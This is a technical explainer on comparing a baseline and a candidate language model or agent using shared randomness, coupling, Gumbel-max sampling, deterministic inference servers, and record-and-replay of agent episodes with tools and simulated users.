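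The choice of identifier for each random number can change how many regressions an evaluator finds. Suppose the baseline and candidate issue refunds through different tools that each fail 30% of the time. If the identifier names only the order, both refunds get the same number and always work or fail together. If it also names the tool, they get separate numbers, and only the baseline's refund works in 21% of pairs. Each tool's failure rate is the same either way, so the right identifier can't be determined from those rates and depends instead on why the tools fail. Using the same number makes sense if the failures share a cause, such as an outage at the bank, and separate numbers make sense if they come from unrelated software faults.

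In an office with 13 tools, the designer can at least list the kinds of events that might occur. That is much harder when an agent has a web browser or a command line, because one version might use a single script to do what the other does with twenty clicks. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can automatically choose which events in the two runs should share random numbers, because that choice defines what the comparison holds fixed.

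Even when the events match, the same random number can have different consequences. In Sakib's simulator, an agent that has triggered a rate limit has to wait before any call will work, so a refund can fail in one run and succeed in the other on the same draw. The agent's earlier actions caused this difference, so the evaluation should count it.

### How quickly two runs diverge

Even two very similar versions will usually act differently at some point in a long episode. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use a coupling argument that shows how long they can stay together. Suppose that, in every state, the two versions can share their draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − a. Then

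P(no difference in the first t steps) ≥ (1 − a)^t

As long as the two versions have chosen the same actions and the environment's random draws have matched, they are in the same state, so they choose the same next action with probability at least 1 − a. If the draws keep matching, their first n actions are all the same with probability at least (1 − a)^n.

In a given state, the smallest possible probability a that the two versions act differently is the total variation distance between their choices, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If the baseline issues a refund 60% of the time, the candidate issues one 61% of the time, and both otherwise ask a manager, the distance is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. With the best coupling, they therefore act differently on 1% of draws. A shared seed doesn't necessarily produce the best coupling, so they may differ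 more often.

The table shows the guaranteed chance that two runs have not yet differed.

| Chance of a different action at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

Two versions that agree 99% of the time at every step may have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without diverging. They can go longer without diverging if they disagree only in rare situations. Runs that have diverged can still reach the same result, so these figures do not measure how many episodes end differently.

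Schulman and colleagues also describe a way to compare actions without running two whole episodes. They save states from earlier runs, restart the simulator from each one, try different actions and continue with the same random numbers. An evaluator can likewise start both versions from a state the baseline reached. If ten steps remain and a is 0.01, the two runs have at least a 90% chance of staying together to the end. However, this requires a simulator that can restore saved states, and it does not test the candidate in situations the baseline never reaches.

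## Sampling from two language models with the same randomness

Even when a simulator gives two language models the same events, each model still samples its text at random. An evaluator who controls the sampling code can make the models share that randomness too.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler picks a special token that ends the answer.

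Several methods can turn random numbers into a token. They all produce each token with the right probability, so they are interchangeable when sampling from one model, but they produce different couplings when two models share random numbers.

Inverse-transform sampling needs only one random number per step. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a number uniformly from the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it.

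The Gumbel-max rule needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary. It draws u_t uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token t, converts it to g_t = −ln(−ln u_t), which follows a Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest total

ln p_t + g_t

where p_t is the token's probability. The largest total always belongs to the token with the smallest value of −ln(u_t)/p_t. These values behave like waiting times for buses that arrive at random, with token t's bus arriving at a rate of p_t. Since the rates add up to 1, token t's bus comes first with probability p_t.

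The sampler's temperature multiplies the noise g_t, so at temperature 0 there is no noise to share. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern software for running language models already uses the Gumbel-max rule because it is efficient on graphics processors. To couple two models, the evaluator gives both the same noise values at each position in the answer. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with a single model, recording the noise from one run and replaying it after a change to the model's input.

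### A three-token example

Suppose an agent is choosing the first word of its next command from "issue", "check" and "ask". The table shows one step in which the baseline and the candidate use the same noise.

| Token | Shared noise | Baseline's probability | Baseline's total | Candidate's probability | Candidate's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| issue | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.40 | −0.72 |
| check | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.51 | 0.25 | −1.29 |
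| ask | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

The baseline picks "issue" and the candidate picks "ask". Such disagreements are uncommon. If the noise for "check" had been 1.90, for example, both would have picked "check".

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give an exact formula for how often two models agree under shared Gumbel noise. If the models' probabilities are p and q, then

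P(same token) = Σ_t 1 / Σ_s max(p_s/p_t, q_s/q_t)

where t runs over the tokens that both models might pick and s over all tokens. Here the formula gives 0.400 + 0.200 + 0.296, or 89.6%. With separate noise, the two versions would agree only 35.5% of the time. The total variation distance between them is 0.1, so no coupling could make them agree more than 90% of the time.

Reaching that maximum in every case requires a sampler with access to both models' probabilities. With Gumbel noise, each model can sample without any information about the other, and agreement is usually only slightly below the maximum. With only two possible tokens, it reaches the maximum. In general, if the distance is d, the models agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), and Daliri and colleagues prove that no method that samples without shared information about the models can guarantee more. They also compared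 Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters and found that agreement was often close to the maximum.

Inverse-transform sampling does slightly worse in the example. The two versions agree 85% of the time with the tokens in the order shown, and would agree 90% if "check" came first. The quantile function worked well for counts of white balls because neighbouring counts are nearly the same result, but neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary may have nothing in common. A small shift along the line can therefore produce an unrelated word.

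### Counterfactual stability

Inverse-transform sampling can also switch tokens unnecessarily. When the shared draw falls between 0.65 and 0.70, the baseline picks "check" and the candidate picks "ask", even though "check" had the largest relative increase in probability, 25% compared with 17% for "ask".

The Gumbel-max rule never makes such a switch. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) defines and proves for this rule. If the baseline picks token i, the candidate can pick a different token j under the same noise only if

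q_j/p_j > q_i/p_i

so j's probability must have grown by a larger factor than i's. The proof takes two lines. The baseline's choice means that ln p_i + g_i > ln p_j + g_j, and the candidate's means that ln q_j + g_j > ln q_i + g_i. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves the condition above.

Other samplers have this property too. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that the Gumbel-max rule is the only natural choice if we assume, following the theory of choice, that the sampler adds independent noise to each option's score and takes the highest total. Outputs alone can't confirm this assumption. Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, point out that observing a system or experimenting on it can't determine which mechanism links its noise to its results. They suggest choosing the mechanism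 that gives the least noisy comparison.

An evaluator of language models can check how outputs are sampled, since the sampler is code that someone chose. Replacing one correct sampler with another can change the number of flips without changing either model's pass probability. Any claim that an upgrade harmed a particular user may therefore depend on the choice of sampler.

Many samplers exclude unlikely tokens, keeping either the k most likely (top-k) or the most likely ones up to a chosen total probability (top-p). Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that counterfactual stability may also fail under these settings. In their experiments, replaying the noise still produced more similar texts than drawing fresh noise.

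### How much sharing the noise saves

Sharing noise on a single question lowers the variance of C − B by 2Cov(B, C), as with common random numbers in general. Corvelo Benz and colleagues state this identity for questions drawn at random from a benchmark, where the evaluator has to calculate the covariance within each question and then average it. Two models' scores on the same questions are correlated even with separate noise, because some questions are harder than others, and sharing noise does not change that part of the covariance.

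Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing noise reduces the variance in two settings. In the first, every question has two possible answers of one token each, both models give each answer a nonzero probability, and the sampler is counterfactually stable. If the models' pass probabilities are p and p′, both pass with probability min(p, p′), which is more than the p × p′ under separate noise, so the covariance is positive. However, the paper acknowledges that an evaluator who can read the two probabilities doesn't need to sample in this setting.

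The second setting allows any single token as an answer, with one correct answer per question. The sampler must use the Gumbel-max rule, and the candidate's probabilities must be close enough to the baseline's. The proof shows that a close enough candidate exists in principle but does not quantify how close it must be. Neither result covers answers of several tokens, so the evidence for longer answers is experimental.

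In the main experiment, two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about college computer science from MMLU, a large exam benchmark. Each model answered every question with a single letter, once for each of ten seeds. Estimating the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with separate noise. The reduction reached 75% for some pairs of models that were more similar, and disappeared for very different models, whose scores were almost uncorrelated.

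Most pairs of models save fewer samples than the best cases. Among pairs drawn from eight Qwen models, sharing noise saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on computer science questions, 61% on school mathematics problems and 32% on programming problems. The pairs most likely to benefit include a model and its quantized copy, which stores the same weights with fewer bits. A model and a lightly retrained version of it may also benefit, but a new generation of model may be too different.

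Evaluators also often run multiple-choice tests at temperature 0, where there is no sampling noise to remove. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used multiple-choice tests because they are a simple setting for measuring the effect.

### Why averages stay the same but win rates change

Shared noise, like any coupling, does not change the average difference between two versions' scores. It can change the win rate, which is the probability that one version scores higher than the other in the same comparison, because that probability depends on how the evaluator pairs their outcomes.

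In the two-answer setting, suppose the weaker model succeeds with probability p and the stronger with probability p′. The table gives the outcomes under each kind of sampling, with figures for p = 0.6 and p′ = 0.7.

| Noise | Only the weaker model succeeds | Only the stronger model succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p(1 − p′) = 0.18 | p′(1 − p) = 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Shared | 0 | p′ − p = 0.10 | 0.10 |

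If the weaker model is the baseline, the first column of results is the rate of outcome regressions. This rate falls from 18% to zero when the evaluator uses the same noise for both models, although the models themselves are unchanged. The zero comes from the sampler's stability, so we can infer from it only that the candidate has a higher pass probability.

With three or more possible answers, a better candidate can choose wrongly on a draw where the baseline chooses correctly. Suppose "ask" is the correct choice in the earlier example. The candidate has a 35% chance of choosing it, and the baseline has a 30% chance. But the probability of "check" grew by a larger factor, so on about 0.4% of draws the baseline picks "ask" and the candidate picks "check".

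When an evaluator ranks three or more models by average win rate, sharing the noise can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A model's win rate here is the share of comparisons in which it alone succeeds, averaged over its two opponents.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability on the first question | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
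| Pass probability on the second question | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average pass probability | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate with separate noise | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
| Win rate with shared noise | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

With separate noise, model 3 has the highest win rate and model 1 the lowest. With shared noise, model 1 has the highest and model 2 the lowest, which matches the order of their average pass probabilities. The rankings differ because a win rate doesn't account for losses. Under separate noise, model 1 wins slightly less often than the others, but it loses less often and ties more. Subtracting losses from wins gives +0.75 points for model 1, −0.75 for model 2 and 0 for model 3 under either kind of sampling, so evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting that difference.

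Corvelo Benz and colleagues then looked for the effect in open-ended answers. They used six Llama models: three with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantized copies of the largest. The models answered 500 questions that people had put to chatbots, with ten seeds per question, and GPT-4o judged each pair of answers, with ties allowed. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter original and its 8-bit copy had win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, which were too close to separate, so they shared first place. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. The order of the other four stayed the same. Ties between the top two models rose by 24%, which probably explains part of the fall in their win rates.

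Among the Qwen models, sharing noise also revealed a difference between a 7-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy, but this time the copy ranked higher. A judge's preferences can therefore slightly favour a compressed model, at least on one set of questions.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that a model's apparent advantage under separate noise may come from the randomness of generation, which is a good reason to share noise when looking for differences between the models themselves. But someone who asks two chatbots the same question gets answers generated with separate noise, so separate sampling better estimates how often that person will prefer one chatbot over the other.

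### Is a shared seed too brittle?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, dismisses fixed seeds as brittle, arguing that they work only on the exact same model. Wang accepts that fixing the seed leaves the average score unchanged, unlike lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote, but instead recommends running each question several times and averaging the results.

Sharing noise can still help when two models have different weights, because the Gumbel-max rule usually keeps the same choice when the probabilities change slightly. It reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters by 40%. In many cases, the Gemma models also agreed on a token almost as often as any coupling would allow.

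The saving from sharing randomness depends on the pair of models and on the task, and an evaluator can't know it in advance. For most of the Qwen pairs, it was less than 10% on the programming problems. By contrast, averaging ten runs per question cuts the variance due to sampling to a tenth for any two models, but it takes ten times as many runs.

Averaging repeated runs and sharing noise can be combined. For the unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.7, averaging ten separate runs of each version reduces the variance of the difference from 0.42 to 0.042. If sharing noise removes 40% of the variance in each pair, the same twenty runs reduce it to about 0.025.

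The analysis must keep the pairs intact to get this benefit. Wang's formulas treat different answers to the same question as independent, which lets an evaluator compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other. This makes good use of separately sampled answers, but it sets the covariance created by shared noise to zero. On coupled data with positive covariance, the formulas would overstate the noise, and shared seeds would appear to have no benefit.

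### What shared noise means after the texts part

Once the two models pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so the shared noise no longer applies to the same decision. Both may still receive the same noise at position 200, but one could be halfway through a calculation while the other is starting an apology. A large noise value for the token "not" then favours "not" in both texts, although the word might fit only one of them. Both answers remain valid samples because the noise is independent of what each model has written.

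Chatzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a single model. Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who sacrifices everything for treasure and ends up alone. They changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve and had the model continue with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, and the captain again searched for the Golden Isle. Soon afterwards the stories diverged, and Maeve's ended with her in the arms of her lost love. When they used fresh noise instead, the story diverged from the original after only a few tokens.

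Another experiment changed one token in each answer to 2,000 chatbot questions and regenerated the text after it. Replaying the original noise gave endings closer to the originals than fresh noise did. This held for both the Gumbel-max rule and inverse-transform sampling, but the Gumbel-max endings were closer to the originals.

Small differences add up over the tokens of a long answer, as they do over the steps of an episode. If two versions are a distance of 0.01 apart at every token, Gumbel noise guarantees only about a 14% chance that their first 100 tokens match, compared with 37% for the best coupling. The actual chance with Gumbel noise will often be closer to 37%. Once the texts diverge, their scores may still be correlated because they share an opening, but sharing noise from then on probably adds little to the correlation. This divergence may be why so few Qwen pairs benefited on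 the programming problems. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, though, because fewer pairs benefited on the single-letter exam answers than on the mathematics problems.

Two texts can also fall out of alignment even when they mean nearly the same thing. If the candidate writes "the refund is now approved" and the baseline writes "the refund is approved", every later word in the candidate's text is one position further along than in the baseline's, so it gets different noise. The random stream shifted in the same way in the simulated office, but in text it is harder to say which events are the same. In an agent episode, an evaluator can at least key the noise to the turn and the position within it, so that both versions start each new message with matching noise.

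Comparing the models on one fixed text avoids the problem. Karvonen and colleagues do this to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. They feed the provider's answer to a trusted copy of the model, apply the same noise at each position, and compare each token in the answer with the one the trusted copy would have picked. If the tokens differ, the gap between their totals measures how much the models disagree. When the provider ran the advertised model, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the advertised model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

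An evaluator can use the same method to find where a candidate would first have departed from the baseline's answer. In the three-token example, the candidate ranked "ask" above "issue" by a gap of 0.27. This comparison shows which choices changed, but not whether the candidate's own answer would have succeeded.

### What the evaluator needs

The two models need the same vocabulary because the noise belongs to particular tokens. Small mismatches are easy to handle. In experiments by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, one Mistral model had 768 more tokens than its predecessors, mostly for purposes such as calling tools, so they sampled from the larger vocabulary and gave the missing tokens a probability of zero in the older models. For models with entirely different vocabularies, they suggest converting both into models that write one character at a time, but the available conversion methods use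 approximations that might change how the models compare.

The evaluator must also control the sampler or have access to the next-token probabilities. With open models, using the same seed and sampling code for both can be enough. If one run continues from a partly written text, the seed alone is not enough, because the random number generator will be at a different place in its sequence. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by saving the generator's state at each token, which takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

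Software that speeds up generation can also break the coupling. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The standard method preserves the large model's probabilities, but its exact output depends on the draft as well as the seed. Daliri and colleagues asked a Gemma model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently, without a drafter and with each of two drafters, and got three different answers. When they used the same Gumbel noise for the draft and the final choice, all three answers matched. An evaluator should therefore turn off speculative decoding or use a version whose output doesn't depend on the drafter.

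A user who can only send prompts to a closed model and receive text can't couple it with another model. Even if the provider offers a seed setting, the user can't see how the sampler uses the seed, and rounding differences on the server can still change the output. If the provider returned the full list of probabilities at every step, the user could add the noise and pick each token, but this would take a separate request per token. A list of only the most likely tokens would restrict the choice to those tokens, much as top-k sampling does.

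Companies that run closed models can use the same noise for both models in their own tests. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that these companies could also give next-token probabilities to public evaluation platforms, in return for comparisons that need fewer samples. Without such access, outside evaluators can still give both models the same questions and average repeated runs, but they can't measure how often the candidate fails when the baseline succeeds with the same noise.

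## Re-running the same agent episode on real servers and tools

Sharing random draws between two runs is most useful when everything else in the runs repeats too. For a software agent, that means the server's arithmetic, the sampling, the tools' replies, the clock and network, and any simulated user. The evaluator can check this simply by running the baseline twice under the same settings. If those two runs end differently, the evaluator can't attribute a difference between baseline and candidate to the upgrade alone.

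Bjarnason and colleagues found that without such control, repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies for solving the task.

### How other users' requests change an answer

The server's arithmetic varies with load, and He traces this to the way batch size changes the order of addition.

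Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1230, because 1234 rounds back to 1230 each time. If one processor core adds 1230 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, their results are 1230 and 8, and the total of 1238 rounds to 1240.

When a batch contains many requests, each core of a graphics processor can compute whole sums by itself, but when it contains few, some cores would sit idle. To save time, the software then splits a sum among several cores and combines the parts. The rounding in one request's results can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

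Horace He shows that the calculations that produce a token do not depend on which core finishes first, so the cores' unpredictable finishing order, which many engineers had blamed, does not cause the answers to vary. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but each user controls only their own requests.

He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

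The remedy is to make every calculation batch-invariant, meaning that the additions for a request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. This is hardest for attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens, because the sums get longer as the text does. To keep the order the same, He's method always cuts these sums into pieces of a fixed size, so a text of 1,000 tokens always gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

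The fixed order makes the server slower. With a smaller model, the server normally took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with better attention code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a common program for serving models. SGLang also calculates Gumbel noise from a seed attached to each request, so an evaluator can reproduce sampled answers as well as those at temperature 0.

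Even with batch invariance, a model can produce different outputs on different hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the calculations reduced the standard deviation to zero. A paired comparison should therefore use the same hardware, software and number format for both versions.

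Repeatable arithmetic gives the evaluator a baseline that always matches itself. The candidate can still choose a different token when two are nearly tied, because its weights differ from the baseline's. In Fan and colleagues' household episodes, for example, if the arithmetic and the simulator both repeated exactly, every loss would be due to the edited weights. But running one seed ten times would then give the same result ten times, so estimating a pass probability still requires many different seeds.

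### Faster ways to make the arithmetic repeat

Three systems published in 2026 try to reduce the slowdown that determinism causes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the server generate tokens at full speed and check them afterwards. The check recalculates a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, so its additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server replaces it with the recalculated one, discards everything after it and continues from there.

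Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without guaranteed repeatability and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request needed a repeatable answer, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens. The method suits a company that runs a few evaluations on the same servers that handle its customers' requests.

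*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size fixed instead. Its server processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This works because, at a fixed batch size, most standard calculations give a request the same result in any position. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant calculations. With only one real request, however, it was slower than the batch-invariant method once the batch had more than 64 places.

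A large evaluation can keep those places full, so CoRun suits it well. However, Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers only a fixed combination of model, hardware and software. They also tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with answers of up to eight tokens.

Each turn of an agent episode usually resends the whole history, and the server saves work by reusing earlier calculations. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of determinism, under which the same prompt and sampler state must give exactly the same token scores however the server batches requests, divides up a prompt or reuses stored calculations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another common serving program, passed all the tests. On Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind. A tiny difference in scores often leaves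 the chosen token unchanged, but over a long episode there are many tokens that such differences could change.

Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built to meet this definition, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their machine-checked proofs of its design assume that the compiler and the processor work correctly. In simulated agent sessions, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes, so an evaluator who needs the stronger guarantee still has to accept slower runs than SGLang's.

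### Hosted models

Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface can't install these fixes. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own interface and a cloud company's. The models judged whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days.

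None of the 14 combinations of model and route repeated every answer, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight rejected a temperature setting of 0, and the four Google ones accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Microsoft warns that answers from its hosted models may vary even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same.

Results also varied with the interface used to reach the model and the day of the run. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its output on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs within each day, but its verdict on one or two prompts changed from the first day to the second. An evaluator who tests the baseline on Monday and the candidate on Tuesday could mistake such a change for an effect of the upgrade.

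*Belief-State Engine* (2026) reduces the risk that a server change affects only one side of a comparison by running both sides on the same day and using a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Alternating runs between the two sides, through the same route, would reduce it further. These steps don't make the sampling draws match.

Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a local server. With eight programs sending requests at once, batch invariance made every answer identical and added 18% to the running time. Without it, the output varied on 58 prompts and the verdict varied on five.

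### Recording a run and replaying it

Even with a repeatable model, an episode can change because a tool returns something new. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the evaluator supplies the tools' replies. A controlled replay holds the data fixed, whereas in a live rerun either the agent or the data may have changed.

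The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the same episode. In Khatchadourian's experiments, one agent handled a record with a negative trade price three times and chose to quarantine it each time. It also called the tool that alerts a human, but only in the first run, so comparing only the final decisions would miss the lost alert. Across 50 such cases, the agent made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls in only 26%.

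*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for turning a recorded failure into a regression test. The tool records the input and output at each of an agent's boundaries, which are its model calls, tool calls and routing decisions. It saves each record under a name and a count, such as the second call to the model. The developer can later run some boundaries live with new code while the others return their recorded outputs.

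In one of the six test cases, a user wants to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the first model call from the recording, so the trading tool receives the same faulty order, and then runs the tool and the second model call live. The test fails with the original tool, which makes the sale again, and passes with a tool that caps the size of a trade and so blocks the order.

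Chronicle's tests gave the right result in all six cases, rejecting the faulty tools and accepting both the repaired ones and harmless edits. Replaying every boundary from the recording could not do this, because the repaired tool would then never run. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded inputs, and the other 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but some might allow a different one, because each recording covers only one input.

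These results give little evidence of how well the method works with real models. The model calls in all six cases come from a fixed program, so the 20 identical replays that Chawla and Koul report show only that the replay mechanism works. Each case has three steps, with no loops or retries, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together. Replay can also go wrong if the developer forgets to mark a boundary. For example, an unrecorded call to the clock returns the current time instead of the time in the original run.

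Chronicle is best suited to testing changes in the code around a model. Testing a new model requires live model calls, and the new model may make requests that have no recorded response.

### When the candidate makes a different call

Suppose the baseline in the simulated office looked up order 1182 and issued a refund, but the candidate checks the refund policy first. The recording has no reply to that check. Chronicle stops with an error if a recorded boundary occurs more or fewer times than before. But it finds replies only by name and count, so a candidate that looked up order 1183 instead could receive the details of order 1182. An evaluator comparing two models should also match the arguments of each call.

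Exact matching can be too strict, because some details change on every run. *Weblica* (2026) records web traffic and removes timestamps and session tokens before looking for a match. *Firefly* (2026) uses a language model to recognise calls with the same meaning, such as two searches that differ only in a plural. Looser matching keeps more episodes going but may hide a real difference, for example if it ignores an account number. If the candidate makes a call that has no match, the evaluator can stop, simulate a reply, or restore a snapshot and run the tool.

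Stopping an episode when the two versions first diverge lets the evaluator compare their decisions up to that point, since both have seen the same history. It doesn't show which version would have completed the task. If the evaluator drops the stopped episodes, the rest are mostly ones where the candidate acted like the baseline, so the evaluator misses both regressions and improvements. Counting the stopped episodes as failures penalises every new approach. Few long episodes would reach the end, since even similar versions soon diverge.

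Some systems return an error instead of stopping, and that error can itself cause the agent to fail. Firefly returns an error when a call differs in meaning from everything in its records. In its successful episodes, 76% of calls exactly matched the reference solution, while in failed episodes 67% differed greatly from it. The agents may have failed because they made poor calls, but the errors could also have caused failures when the calls were reasonable.

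Simulating a reply lets the episode finish. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, finds the eight most similar recorded calls and has a language model write a plausible reply based on them. It stores these replies separately from real ones. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) instead trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real tool interfaces.

Simulating some of the replies still allows complete episodes to be compared. But if the baseline gets real replies and the candidate gets simulated ones, the simulator may cause the difference in their results. It is fairer to run both versions with the same simulator and return the same reply whenever they make the same call in the same state. The replies also have to stay consistent within an episode. For example, if the simulator reports that a refund succeeded, a later lookup shouldn't return an old recording that shows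 the order without a refund.

Restoring a snapshot gives the strongest comparison. The evaluator returns the environment to its state just before the new call, then runs the call on the real tool. If the candidate made all the earlier calls itself, the result is a complete candidate episode that starts the same way as the baseline's. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) does this in a deterministic simulator, where two branches have identical histories and differ only in the change under study.

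Snapshots of ordinary software vary in what they save. *RippleCP* (2026) saves a coding agent's files and transcript but not its running programs, and takes about 4 seconds to save and 10 to restore. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running programs, including a browser's memory, and can start several branches from one snapshot. But it has to close network connections, and it does not guarantee that two branches will run the same way when they use outside services. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return to an earlier state in milliseconds if a copy is still in memory.

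A snapshot of the agent's machine also leaves out changes made elsewhere, such as in a company's online database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles these by recording how to reverse each supported change, for example by keeping the original values of database rows. In its system and database administration tasks, managing snapshots added 1% to 3% to the completion time. But some actions can't really be reversed, such as sending an email that someone has already read. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the agent a private copy of each service.

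Once any part of an episode runs live, the recorded baseline is no longer a fair comparison. Suppose both versions pass an item 70% of the time. If the evaluator picks recordings in which the baseline succeeded and runs the candidate live from the start, 30% of the episodes will look like regressions. If the evaluator picks recorded failures, 70% will look like repairs. The evaluator should instead run several fresh branches of both the baseline and the candidate, starting from the same snapshot at about the same time.

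### Simulated users

When a second language model plays the customer, replaying its recorded messages fails for the same reason as replaying a tool's recorded outputs. If the baseline asked for the order number but the candidate asks why the customer wants a refund, the recorded reply answers the wrong question. The evaluator can either stop there and compare only the conversation so far, or let that model write a new reply.

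Letting the simulator reply to each version lets an evaluator compare whole conversations with the same simulated customer. Both versions should use the same simulator model, with the same instructions, private facts and random draws. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* describes a method that saves a snapshot of the conversation, the tools' state, the simulator's context and the seed before each user turn. The method uses these snapshots to try different user replies, but an evaluator could also use them to start both versions from the same point. If the simulator runs on a local server with repeatable arithmetic, identical conversations will get identical replies, even when the agents are hosted models.

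The choice of simulator can still affect the result. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that a simulated user controls when the agent receives information and sometimes takes actions of its own. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

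Using the same simulated user for both systems therefore reduces noise but doesn't remove these biases. A candidate that has become worse at asking for missing details may show no regression if the simulated customer volunteers them. Testing with several simulators would show whether a result depends on one of them, but not whether it holds for real people.

### What each setting allows

For each way of running the model with each set of tools, the table shows what the baseline's and candidate's runs can share. The entries apply when the two models have the same vocabulary and the simulated user runs on a local server.

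| Layer | Local open model, sandboxed tools | Hosted model, sandboxed tools | Local open model, live web | Hosted model, live web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | yes, with a deterministic server and the same hardware | no | yes, with a deterministic server and the same hardware | no |
| Sampling draws | yes | rarely; a seed setting is no guarantee | yes | rarely; a seed setting is no guarantee |
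| Starting state | yes, from a snapshot | yes, from a snapshot | only on the agent's own machine | only on the agent's own machine |
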